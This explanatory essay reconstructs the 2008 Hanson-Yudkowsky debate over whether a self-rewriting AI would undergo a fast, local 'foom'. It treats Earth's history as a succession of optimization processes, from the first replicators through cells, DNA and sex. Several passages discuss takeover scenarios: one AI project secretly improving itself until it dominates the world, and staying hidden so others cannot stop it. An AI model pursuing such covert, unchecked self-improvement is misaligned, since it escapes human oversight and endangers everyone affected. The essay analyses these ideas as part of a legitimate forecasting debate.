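# Earth's History Told as a Succession of Optimization Processes

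## The 2008 debate and the ideas it assumes

In 2008, the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the history of life on Earth as a succession of optimization processes, meaning searches that find rare, well-working designs among a vast number of useless ones. In his account, natural selection came first and worked alone for billions of years. Human brains came next, once language let people preserve and add to what earlier people had learned. He used this history to argue that an artificial intelligence able to redesign itself would be the next such process, and that only the origin of life would compare with it as a break with the past. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed publicly and at length, and put forward a history of his own.

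Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, after training in physics and philosophy and nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in 2008 was called the Singularity Institute. He worked on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of building a machine whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes. Their posts, and their comments on them, fill the first four hundred pages of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by MIRI.

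Hanson wanted to predict how fast the world's total capacity grows, when that rate will next jump, and how far. He gave numbers, and expected the economy to double every week to month after the next jump. Yudkowsky wanted to predict what happens when a mind can rewrite itself. He made rough guesses at how fast and how far such a mind would rise, but did not believe that any mathematics could predict its course. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves. Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had never thought of doing this. He wrote that his view of optimization was strong enough to predict that things should speed up at some point, but too loose to predict that a doubling time should fall by half. Both men drew on the same past events, Hanson to support numerical claims about growth rates and Yudkowsky to support a looser claim about causes.

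### Optimization, and how to count it

If the parts of a car were put together at random, the result would almost never roll, let alone carry a traveller as well as the original did. Relative to what a traveller wants, then, the car is very improbable. In a June 2008 post, Yudkowsky used the term "optimization process" for anything that can produce this kind of improbability. The search space is all the designs or plans that the search could in principle reach. For an engineer it holds every arrangement of the parts, and for a chess player every legal line of play. Natural selection searches among possible organisms, and its criterion is how well an organism copies itself. Yudkowsky called this last case an approximation, since neither evolution nor people pursue perfectly consistent goals.

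Later in 2008, in the post *Optimization*, he made the example more exact. A Toyota Corolla contains about 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. If you tried one random arrangement of them in every Planck interval (an extremely short unit of time), it would take many times the age of the universe to hit on a wagon with wheels. A tiny fraction of the possible arrangements would be faster and safer cars than the Corolla. The Corolla is still optimized, because only a minute fraction of the arrangements are working cars at all, and its designers had to find one of them.

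The same post explains how to put a number on this. Rank all the possible outcomes by the criterion. Count those that rank at least as high as the outcome the process in fact reached, and divide by the total. The fraction is the chance that a single blind draw would have done as well. Turn the fraction upside down, take the logarithm to base 2, and you have the power of the process in bits:

bits = log<sub>2</sub>(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

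Suppose an engineer chooses one of 1,024 possible bridges, and only three others are at least as good. Counting her choice, that makes 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, so she has exerted 8 bits of optimization. If she had found the single best bridge, the figure would be 10 bits. A process that exerts 20 bits can hit a target that makes up about one millionth of the possibilities.

Luck can produce modest scores on this scale. The best of a trillion random outcomes will score about 40 bits, because 2 to the power 40 is about 1.1 trillion, but doubling the number of draws adds only one bit. This is why Yudkowsky accepted that a lifeless universe could occasionally produce a 40-bit result but not a 1,000-bit one. A result of 1,000 bits would take about 2 to the power 1,000 draws, a number with 302 digits, and stars and planets do not supply that many.

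This measure requires a criterion for ranking outcomes, and we aren't given one for an unfamiliar process. Yudkowsky answered that we may infer a criterion wherever doing so helps us predict. For example, a spectator can predict that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, will win its game without being able to predict a single move. Yudkowsky conceded that no optimization is happening where the ranking is circular, as when gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A.

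A reader of the post objected that if you ignore time and resources, the most powerful method is usually to try everything. The post had suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and Yudkowsky kept the word "intelligence" for optimization that is efficient in this sense. Another reader pointed out that a man who can build a vehicle from a junkyard might manage only a litter on a desert island, so it is unclear whose power is being measured. Yudkowsky replied that this was why he spoke of processes, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers.

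The most serious weakness in applying the measure to history is that nobody can do the count outside small, formal problems, as the post notes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) went further and granted that the narrowness of the target a search hits does not match up well with most of what historians can observe. No one has a graph of bits against time for the Cambrian or the Bronze Age. Hanson's quantities, population and resource use, are crude, but people can at least estimate them.

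### Object level and meta level

Yudkowsky's other basic distinction is between the thing being improved and the process that improves it. In a world without humans, cats and butterflies are on the object level, while natural selection, with or without sexual recombination, is on the meta level. The object level is far more complicated, as a cat's anatomy shows when compared with the recipe of mutating, recombining and reproducing that led to it. Humans complicate this distinction, because natural selection produced the human brain, which itself designs things such as bridges.

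In December 2008 Yudkowsky replaced the pair with a finer scale of five levels. Designing a bridge involves all five. Natural selection built the brain, and the brain's circuitry does the thinking, mostly without the person being aware of it. Some of that thinking goes into science, which is knowledge about how to find things out. Science yields knowledge of gravity, which people use to design the bridge. Yudkowsky called the boundaries between levels "semi-arbitrary", though he thought one has to draw them somewhere.

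Yudkowsky's case depends on the claim that the meta level has so far been almost unchanged by its own products, and that a self-rewriting AI would end this. Hanson objected that the argument then depends heavily on which innovations count as meta. Yudkowsky seemed to think that meta-level innovations raise the rate of growth and object-level ones do not, and economists already had a large literature on which changes raise growth rates. Hanson's worry is fair, because if we can classify an invention as meta after seeing that growth sped up, no history could ever count against the theory.

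### From Good's machine to takeoff

The idea of a runaway in machine intelligence predates both men's work. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. In the paragraph that Yudkowsky quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

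The definition does not specify how much each machine improves on the last. If the improvements shrink with each machine, the series may level off a little above where it began. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the premise that rules this out, calling it the "proportionality thesis". It says that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good had assumed something similar, and Hanson and Yudkowsky's later debate was mostly about whether it holds.

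*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998), written partly in reply to Hanson, already contained a version of the takeoff argument. It relates an AI's intelligence, the efficiency of its code and its computing power. More intelligence lets the AI tune its code, and better code yields more intelligence. If the gains shrink from round to round, the AI gets stuck. Past what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point, each gain produces another at least as large. He guessed that a program would stall for a while, then improve suddenly from somewhere below the human level and pass it quickly. He allowed that the philosopher Max More could be right to doubt an immediate jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, but thought a program could stay at the human level for ten years at most. The argument rests mainly on how programs and neurons work.

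Yudkowsky brought the long history of optimizers into the debate on 23 June 2008, in a post he called a down payment on his views. Hanson, who had published his own estimates of the next jump in growth earlier that month, replied the same day with "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism".

The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that plans to secretly use a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied with posts on the first replicators, on brains and, from 1 December, on AI. Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts, and the main exchange wound down in mid-December.

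### How fast, and how local

In an abrupt takeoff, AI goes from weak to overwhelmingly powerful within days to months. The debaters mostly called this a "hard takeoff" or "foom". On 1 December Yudkowsky described it as taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Ten days later he was less strict, saying his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. He reasoned that calendar time is the wrong measure for a machine. A chip that performs two billion operations a second gets through about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential operations in a week, about 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in about a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window.

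In a local takeoff, a single project or machine pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. A takeoff can be fast without being local, because an entire economy of AI systems could take off together, trading parts and improvements as firms do now. Hanson expected something much like this. He thought the world's growth rate might rise by two or three orders of magnitude within several years. Yudkowsky noted that Hanson objected to the word "local", while most critics objected to "fast".

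A slow takeoff can stay local, but it needs secrecy or protection that a one-week takeoff does not. When Yudkowsky conceded the two years, Hanson pointed out that if outsiders could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

On 18 November Hanson summarized where he and Yudkowsky agreed and disagreed. He thought they agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. He also thought they agreed that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, even if progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. They differed modestly on which approach would succeed first. Hanson expected it to be emulation, which means scanning a human brain and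 running it on a computer, while Yudkowsky expected it to be hand-coded AI. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, and without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

The second number is Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky did not dispute it in his printed reply, saying only that Hanson gave him too much credit, since the idea was Good's. The number may well be too low, because two weeks later Yudkowsky called a fast, local rise in capability "likely". Even if it is accurate, the two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, on an event that both men thought could decide the future.

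Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how big a leap they were discussing. On 10 December Hanson described it as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He had in mind some years of work to push the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it could build molecular machinery, and further growth after that.

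Neither man persuaded the other. They debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and the 2013 book includes the transcript, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and Yudkowsky's paper on the "microeconomics" of the intelligence explosion. In that paper Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question of how much more thinking power an AI gains when it uses thinking power to improve itself. If the returns are poor, the process fizzles out. If they are modest, AI adds to a world economy that keeps compounding, but faster. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If the returns are high, Good's explosion follows. Yudkowsky left the question open and proposed that each side write down its curves of return on investment so that people could use the historical record to rule some of them out.

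## The argument from history, step by step

When Yudkowsky wrote his post of 23 June 2008, he complained that he was having to present his ideas out of order. The book by Hanson and Yudkowsky contains the whole post, whose argument has six steps.

1. Natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes. Most animal brains had little effect as searchers. A cat learns during its life, but what it has learned dies with it, so nothing builds up. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither could work out how to build the other's. Humans can make almost anything, and they pass on what they learn. They are also much faster than selection, which needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

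2. For long stretches the searcher hardly changes. Selection shapes genes, but genes very rarely reshape selection. People invent sciences, but they do it with the same brain regions as the first farmers. Yudkowsky compared the searcher to an interpreter, a program that reads and runs other programs. A programmer can rewrite those other programs endlessly while the interpreter stays the same. This is his "protected meta level".

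3. Discoveries speed up anyway, because one discovery opens the way to others. Yudkowsky described a jumper going from island to island, where good islands tend to lie next to better ones. The jumper keeps landing on better islands, but its legs don't change.

4. Occasionally a discovery does change the searcher a little, and then a new epoch begins in which everything goes faster. His examples were cells, DNA and sex for natural selection, and writing and science for people. He did not think the biological ones were very clever. A good programmer would think of bundling genes together, or shuffling them, within ten minutes. They made such a difference because selection had started out so inefficient.

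5. An AI that understood its own source code and could rewrite it would have no protected level. The machine's basic instructions and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but they don't do any of the searching.

6. The AI's progress over time would therefore look completely different from anything on Earth since the first replicator.

The last step requires an AI good enough that its changes improve its ability to make further changes. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak AI would get nowhere, just as a chimpanzee would if you told it to rewrite its own brain.

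The claim that the brain stays the same needs qualifying, because learning physically changes it. In blind people who read Braille, for example, parts of the brain that normally handle vision process touch. Yudkowsky did not deny that training affects the brain, but he thought the effect was shallow. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, did not make its discoverer a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and no amount of training turns a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein. These examples show that people can't choose to redesign their own thinking, which is enough for his argument, but they don't show that the brain's wiring is fixed.

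### Power in, product out

Hanson's graphs plot population or output against time. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong graph, and wanted one that shows how much improvement a given amount of searching produces. Its horizontal axis would be the total search effort so far (optimization power in), and its vertical axis the resulting improvement (optimized product out).

The choice makes little difference while the searcher stays the same. If selection works at a constant rate, twice the time means twice the searching, so the two graphs have the same shape. Their shapes differ when the product of the search makes the searcher more powerful. Yudkowsky called this folding the graph in on itself, and explained it in a comment that November using the example of a wheelbarrow. If someone pushes the wheelbarrow at a constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If its speed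 is instead proportional to how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve.

Economies also grow exponentially, so folding a straight line doesn't break with the past by itself. A break requires either that the new curve double much faster than economies do, or that the original relation between effort and improvement be better than a straight line. In the same comment, Yudkowsky claimed that if you fit any reasonable curves to the history of optimization and then fold them, the result is either flat or explosive, depending on whether the AI is past a threshold. He wrote this in a rush and did not fit any curves.

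An obvious objection is that each improvement might need exponentially more rewriting than the one before, which would keep the folded curve nearly flat. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant power, and that each further step towards humans does not seem to have taken exponentially longer. This is the only place in the post where he used history as evidence about the shape of the curve. The evidence is not strong, because nobody has a scale for comparing those steps. Also, a change that is easy for blind mutation to find might be hard for an engineer, or the reverse. In a section of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky discussed how these two kinds of difficulty relate.

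He illustrated the choice of graph with two inventions that might come next. One was a series of drugs that each raise people's intelligence by five IQ points. These would change the protected level only slightly, so he could believe that the economy would go on growing much as before, but double in about seven years instead of the roughly fifteen it took at the time. The other was an AI that thinks millions of times faster than people, improves its own code and builds things with molecular machinery. He saw no reason why this AI should take as long as a month to double anything. He objected to forecasting one month whichever invention came next, since that would be far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the AI.

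Hanson answered that he had not made that forecast. His estimate was unconditional: it allowed for his uncertainty about which innovation would come next, and he did not claim that every innovation would have the same effect. This is a good answer, since a single best guess of one month is compatible with seven years for one invention and a day for another. He also pointed out that neither of them had said the next big innovation would be AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of mental work), so their estimates were not yet in conflict. In a later edited version of the post, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky left the drugs out.

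### What sets the speed of a search

On 21 November Yudkowsky explained what he thought determined optimization velocity, the speed at which a search accumulates useful design information. He named three factors:

- The slope, meaning how many better designs lie close to the current one, and how much better they are.
- The resources, such as the number of animals in a population or the computing power a program can use.
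- The efficiency, meaning how much searching a given amount of resources buys. This depends on how the searcher works.

When a mutation helps a species get more food from the same land, the population grows, so more new mutations appear in each generation, and evolution may speed up. Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the mathematics, that its speed would rise with the logarithm of the population. By that rule, going from a thousand animals to a million would only double the speed. Past a certain size, more animals would not speed it up further, because every useful mutation within reach would already be turning up. If the population and the slope both stayed constant, improvements would accumulate at a steady rate until the genome held as much information as selection could protect from damage. He thought biologists could test the rule in a laboratory, but not from fossils alone.

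The protected level in the June post corresponds to efficiency, and discoveries that open the way to others change the slope. This leaves resources, which the June post had mostly ignored. Yudkowsky had written there that optimizers had run at a constant rate throughout history. This may be roughly true of a single human brain, but the number of brains has grown enormously. He had already accepted, in a comment on Hanson's reply in June, that farming might have affected the meta level simply by feeding many more people who could think. If population helps determine how fast people make discoveries, then Hanson's graphs show part of the power going in as well as the product coming out, and they are less obviously the wrong graphs than Yudkowsky had claimed.

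The three factors also make it harder to infer why growth sped up. Yudkowsky noted that growth can accelerate exponentially with no change to the searcher if having more knowledge creates more opportunities to improve that knowledge. An economist can't tell from a growth graph alone whether people became better at searching, there were more of them, or they reached a part of the search space with easier discoveries.

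### Hanson's reply, and what Yudkowsky retracted

In *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism* Hanson read the June post as a theory of what determines growth rates, and ranked innovations by how much the theory implied they should matter:

| Rank | Kind of innovation | Hanson's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new dominant optimization process | Natural selection, brains with culture, full AGI |
| 2 | An improvement to such a process | Cells, sex, writing, science |
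| 3 | A discovery that opens the way to others | None given |

He took this to predict that growth rates rose most when natural selection and human culture appeared, much less with second-rank innovations, and least at other times. He thought the fossil record gave this ranking little support. The more recent record seemed to him to count against it, because growth rates rose by similar amounts with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He also complained that Yudkowsky had offered no theoretical argument for the ranking.

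Two of Hanson's other points concern the argument's logic more than the historical record. One is that Yudkowsky had not explained how unequal the next transition would be. This is a gap because the six steps bear only on whether a takeoff would be fast, not on whether it would be local.

Hanson also distinguished the ability to change yourself from the wisdom to do it well. An AI might have full access to its own code without knowing how to improve it, so he concluded that an invention that only gave it this access might not be among the most dramatic transitions. Yudkowsky made almost the same point with his chimpanzee example. The two disagreed about how likely an AI was to get past the stage where it has access but can't use it well, and about how fast it would improve after that.

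In the comments, Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into the post, saying he had not even thought of farming when he listed major innovations. Hanson then asked why, if the changes Yudkowsky called meta-level did not cause past speed-ups, we should worry that a future one will. The rest of the exchange centers on this question.

Yudkowsky returned to this in November with two posts. In one he argued that growth in numbers is a poor measure of optimization. He imagined a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day and is 20% better at hunting. It replaces the old kind, and the land now supports fewer wolves, even though evolution has found a better design. He also recalled that an investor, either Warren Buffett or Charlie Munger, hated to hear about technical improvements in certain industries, because a company might spend millions to cut its costs by 30% and then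 have to pass the whole saving on to customers to stay competitive.

Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't usefully connect his ideas to the historical record, he had better have some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on what you want to predict. He said you need a close fit to the data to predict how fast the next economy will double, but much less to predict that nobody will find fossil rabbits from before the first complex animals. He counted whether AI's takeoff would be smooth among the easy questions, because he thought only a narrow range of curves would produce a smooth one. But Hanson did not accept that the range was narrow, so calling the question easy assumes much of what Yudkowsky was trying to show.

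In the other post, the one with the three factors, he said his view was "nothing as simple" as meta-level determinism. Some discoveries have huge effects without changing the searcher, because they open up a large new part of the search space. He also had trouble deciding which innovations were meta. He called it a "matter of taste" whether cells counted. He suggested that DNA might count because it opened up so many new designs, then said his categories were already breaking down. This strengthens Hanson's earlier worry about the classification, since by that rule any discovery with large enough consequences could count as meta.

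Yudkowsky then restated his thesis, calling the past "the picture without recursion" and asking readers to imagine adding recursion, meaning a searcher that improves itself. In June he had claimed that changes to the searcher began new epochs, and had treated a self-rewriting AI as the extreme case. Now he treated the past as a baseline in which the searcher hardly ever changed. This version is harder to refute because it doesn't predict when growth sped up, but for the same reason history gives it less support. We can't learn how much difference a self-improving searcher would make from a period when the searcher stayed nearly fixed.

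Hanson replied that they could agree an innovation's effect depends on much more than whether it is meta, and that meta innovations may well be bigger on average. Four days later Yudkowsky set out an early version of his five levels, with evolution at the root, and wrote that changes nearer the root have greater impacts. This sounds a lot like the ranking he had just rejected. It is consistent with his earlier position only if he meant "other things being equal", which Hanson had already accepted in June.

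### Why expect a future speed-up?

One response to Hanson's question is that the searcher has changed too few times for us to learn much. Yudkowsky argued that such changes are rare because evolution can't plan ahead, so a mutation that would make evolution itself work better dies out unless it helps its carriers within a generation or two. He thought any creative biologist could think of five good improvements to evolution in five minutes, most of them more complicated than the wheel, which has evolved only three times that we know of. An engineer who can plan ahead could make changes that evolution never would. This explains why there are few examples, but not why the few we have don't line up clearly with the speed-ups.

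He could say that they did speed up the search, but population figures don't show it, as with the wolves. That may well be true, but then we can't use those figures to support his claim in June that everything went faster after each change. Or he could say that the effects were delayed, since a better searcher shows its value only through the discoveries it goes on to make. That is plausible for writing, but if the delay can be any length, almost any later speed-up would fit.

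Hanson gave a partial answer in October 2022. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he credited four great speed-ups to meta-innovation, which he defined as innovation in how we try new things and spread the better versions. The first two were natural selection and human culture, which he had also put at the top of Yudkowsky's supposed ranking. But he added that sex, language, writing and electronic computing all looked like big meta-innovations, and that none of them seemed to change the growth rate at the time. He suspected that they were necessary for later speed-ups but not sufficient. If this is right, changes to the search process drove the past speed-ups, but most promising changes of this kind did not produce one by themselves. A self-rewriting AI would be a strong candidate for the next speed-up, but it might not be enough by itself either.

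This argument has the same problem that Hanson had found in Yudkowsky's. Hanson took steady growth as a sign that there was almost no net meta-innovation, so he too was judging what counts as meta-innovation partly by its effect on growth. He also thought that all four speed-ups came from better ways of spreading innovations rather than creating them. A self-rewriting AI would mainly be better at creating them, so it doesn't fit his pattern very well either.

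I think Yudkowsky's best answer is that the earlier changes did not feed back on themselves. Sex changed how selection works, but selection did not then produce a series of further changes to itself, each making the next easier. A self-improving AI might produce such a series. If so, the size of the effects of sex or writing matters little, and the question is whether each improvement leads to at least one more.

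Hanson questioned whether this kind of feedback is new. Many innovations have let people change things they previously had to accept, and each made it easier to improve everything else, so he asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to the mind "recursive". Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how much of an improvement you can put back into making better tools, which can then make even better tools. This is a matter of degree, and we can't use history to estimate the amount for a mind that rewrites itself, because there has never been one.

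Yudkowsky had conceded much of this at the start. In the June post he called the whole argument "mere analogic reasoning" and wrote that an AI doing its own AI research would not really be like a graph of Earth's history folded in on itself. He thought such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best. He also said he was choosing between analogies based on many other beliefs he had not yet posted, so a reader of that post alone could not check the choice.

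## The first replicators, cells, DNA and sex

In November 2008 Yudkowsky restarted his history from the beginning. He wanted to find out whether he and Hanson disagreed about the past, because he thought they could settle such a disagreement more easily than one about the future. His post "The First World Takeover" (chapter 7 of the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky) is about the first replicator, the first molecule or group of molecules that made copies of itself.

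### Before and after the first copy

Yudkowsky wrote that for about nine billion years after the Big Bang, how common something was depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it lasted. Stars are common partly because they last a long time. But a star that burned longer or brighter than its neighbors did not pass on those qualities to later stars, so improvements did not accumulate.

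The draws were not completely independent. Stars made planets more likely, and planets made it more likely that the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, would form in a pool somewhere. Yudkowsky thought the first replicator might have been a strand of RNA a few dozen units long that formed by accident, or a catalytic hypercycle, a group of chemicals in which each helps the next to form and the last helps the first.

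A reader objected that lifeless processes optimize too, since rainwater finds short routes from the mountains to the sea. Water also builds on earlier results, because each flood deepens the channels that earlier floods cut. Yudkowsky's statement that the early universe had only blind search is therefore a little too strong. But a river does not produce other rivers with slight variations on its course, so a good route in one valley does not improve the routes in the next.

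Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a replicator that has a chance of 10<sup>-30</sup> of forming by accident. If it makes 10<sup>10</sup> copies of itself, someone looking at things at random on all the planets with tidal pools becomes 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely to find the pattern, so the chance rises to 10<sup>-20</sup>. Copying has reduced the pattern's improbability from about 100 bits to about 66, a gain of about 33 bits. Each doubling of the number of copies adds one bit, just as doubling the number of blind draws does, but a replicator doubles its numbers by copying itself.

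Copying alone has limits, though. Earth contains about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms, so if the replicator had turned the whole planet into copies of itself, it would have gained fewer than 170 bits, and the copies would have been no better than the original. Yudkowsky thought the important thing was that some copies contained errors. A few of these errors produced better replicators, which made more copies, some with new errors.

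For example, suppose that a better replicator differs from the first in three places, and that each change appears in one copy in a thousand. All three appear together in only one copy in a billion. But if each change is useful by itself, copies with the first change multiply until they are common, and the second change then appears in one in a thousand of those. The search takes roughly three thousand trials instead of a billion. This works only if every step is useful immediately, which is the sense in which Yudkowsky calls natural selection "myopic".

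Yudkowsky concluded that what matters is the search, not the quantity of copies. Any mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed all the copies of the first replicator, but it didn't search for anything. He imagined a small device that calculates how well a pattern would replicate, then examines similar patterns, giving more attention to the better ones. It would find the same designs with almost no material. He also imagined someone replacing the first few tons of replicators with a few dozen cells from the future, such as algae and bacteria. The mass of life would fall, but life would jump ahead by billions of years. He thought a "handful" of doublings would then make up the lost mass. It would take about fifty, which is still very little time on the scale he was discussing.

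These examples show that a search does not need much material in principle. In evolution, however, the search and its material are hard to separate, because the copies carry out the search, as Yudkowsky said himself. A replicator with more copies gets more trials. The mass of life therefore gives some indication of how fast the search is going, although it does not distinguish a ton of primitive replicators from a ton of bacteria.

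Hanson replied that he couldn't imagine Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about anything important in this account. Hanson did think life probably began before Earth formed, which would shorten the nine billion years. Yudkowsky said he had expected Hanson to dispute his interpretation or emphasis, not the history. Hanson answered that twenty-one years of marriage had taught him not to pick fights about emphasis when there were clearer disagreements.

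Yudkowsky thought that nobody could have foreseen the first replicator by extending earlier trends, because nothing like it had happened before. An observer would have had to work out from the behavior of atoms that a new kind of process had begun. He regarded a self-improving AI as an event of the same size. A reader objected that nothing before life hinted at what was coming, whereas Hanson already expected an enormous speed-up and had models that gave a reason for it. The origin of life shows that trends can fail completely, but not whether a forecast that already includes a sharp break will fail too.

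Yudkowsky also inferred that the first replicator must have been extremely improbable, because otherwise we would see life all over the sky. This inference assumes that the improbable step was the first one. If replicators were common but cells or intelligence almost never followed, the sky would look just as empty.

### Which inventions changed the searcher

Two days later Yudkowsky went through the main events in the history of life to see which changed how evolution searches and which only opened new areas to the same kind of search.

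He thought the main effect of the cell was to make a group of genes succeed or fail together. A loose molecule in a pool gains little from making something useful, because the molecules around it can use the product just as well. Inside a cell, the product stays near the genes that produced it, and different molecules can specialize. He counted this mostly as new ground, though he found it hard to classify. He also noted that, to his knowledge, genetic algorithms (programs that evolve designs by mutation and selection) had not produced anything like the interlocking parts of a single cell, which suggested to him that the step to cells may have been hard.

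Before DNA, as Yudkowsky understood it, the same molecule had to have a shape that did useful chemistry and also be easy to copy. DNA stores the information while other molecules do the chemistry, which makes many more designs possible. DNA also changed the search process directly, because it carries information with fewer errors and so lets a lineage store more in total. Yudkowsky guessed, without having looked up the standard theory, that DNA came after cells.

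Copying accuracy limits how much information a genome can store. If copying gets each letter wrong one time in a hundred, a genome of 100 letters has a 37% chance of being copied once without an error. A genome of 1,000 letters has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Selection can't preserve a design that is almost never copied intact, so a replicator with this error rate has to stay short. If the error rate falls to one in a million, a genome of a million letters is copied intact as often as the 100-letter genome was before. This ten-thousandfold increase in length does not depend on any particular gene being better.

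Yudkowsky's entire comment on filamentous prokaryotes (threads of cells without a nucleus) and single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) was "Meh, so what." This seems too dismissive of the eukaryotes, given his own view that one of the main lessons of this history is that one thing leads to another. Animals, plants and fungi all consist of eukaryotic cells, and so do all the organisms that have the kind of sex he was discussing.

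Sex was his standard example of a change to the searcher. Evolution without it is a cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, and sex adds the mixing of genes from two parents. He counted the many-celled animals that came later only as new ground. Their cells carry identical genes but take on different jobs, which makes a huge range of bodies possible without changing how evolution works. He suggested that nerve cells then made large moving animals possible by carrying signals from one side of the body to the other. He saw little else that changed the searcher between the first sexual animals and humans, even though brains were becoming more sophisticated.

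### Hanson's fossil test

Hanson had already compared the June version of the theory with the fossil record. He listed five dramatic events, with dates from his unpublished 1998 paper and a 1994 article by J. William Schopf, who studied the earliest fossils. These estimates are old and uncertain. The table shows the events and dates beside Yudkowsky's November interpretation.

| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's reading |
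|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Mostly new ground, arguably a change to the searcher |
| Filamentous prokaryotes | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | A change to the searcher |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 | New ground |

Hanson thought that perhaps two of the five events were improvements to the searcher, and that none was the arrival of a new searcher. He added that the beginning of human culture isn't remotely as noticeable as these events. He acknowledged that the fossil record is poor and concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the idea that changes to the searcher matter most.

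Even this modest conclusion slightly overstates what the test can show. Natural selection began before the first cells, among molecules that leave no fossils, so the record could not have shown its arrival. DNA is missing from the list for the same reason. Lists like this include events that changed what organisms looked like, and a large improvement in copying accuracy might not do that for a very long time.

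The gaps between the dates don't show whether sex sped everything up either. Many-celled animals appeared 0.5 billion years after sex, which is shorter than the two gaps before sex, 1.7 and 0.7 billion years. But the shortest gap, 0.3 billion years, came first, long before sex. Four gaps are too few to tell a pattern from chance, particularly since some of the events may not belong on the list.

Yudkowsky replied, also in Hanson and Yudkowsky, that biologists had long tried to measure progress in evolution and had mostly failed. Before the 1960s, many assumed that life had progressed, with humans at the top. The biologist George Williams questioned this in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. If progress means greater complexity, you have to decide at which stage of life to measure an animal. A frog's genome holds instructions for a tadpole as well as an adult, which might make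 a frog more advanced than a mammal.

Williams's best example was the liver fluke, a supposedly simple parasite. It starts out as a swimmer, then burrows into a snail, where it changes form and reproduces asexually. Its offspring burrow out and swim to a blade of grass, where they lie dormant until a sheep eats them, and they mature inside the sheep. Williams also noted that fishery biologists feared archaic fish such as the bowfin and the lamprey because these competed so well with modern fish.

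Yudkowsky recalled a similar dispute over the Cambrian explosion, the period when the main groups of animals separated. One side saw a burst of creativity and wondered why evolution had been so slow since. The other side answered that the first members of these groups did not differ much at the time. The split looks important because we know what their descendants became.

Yudkowsky said he would instead measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. This is hard to determine from fossils, but biologists can measure something close to it in microbes, which go through thousands of generations in a few years.

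### What sex does to the speed of evolution

Yudkowsky wrote that he would be surprised to learn that sex had no effect on the velocity of evolution. He expected sex to speed up the replacement of old adaptations and to increase the amount of information that a species can protect from mutation. He was much less sure what the observable effects would be. Sex might lead to more species by speeding up evolution, or to fewer if sharing genes holds a population together.

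Most theoretical and experimental work supports his view that sex makes evolution faster, as Melián, Alonso and colleagues (2012) noted in *Does Sex Speed Up Evolutionary Rate and Increase Biodiversity?* They also noted that sex can slow evolution, because it tends to remove major genetic rearrangements, requires effort to find a mate, and exposes organisms to predators and infections.

Biologists have two main explanations for the faster rate, and both start from the fact that an asexual organism passes on its whole genome or nothing. First, if two useful mutations arise in different asexual individuals, their descendants compete and one of the mutations usually dies out, whereas sex can combine both in a single genome. Second, a useful mutation can arise in an individual that already carries harmful ones. Without sex, its descendants inherit the harmful mutations along with the useful one,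 but sex can separate them.

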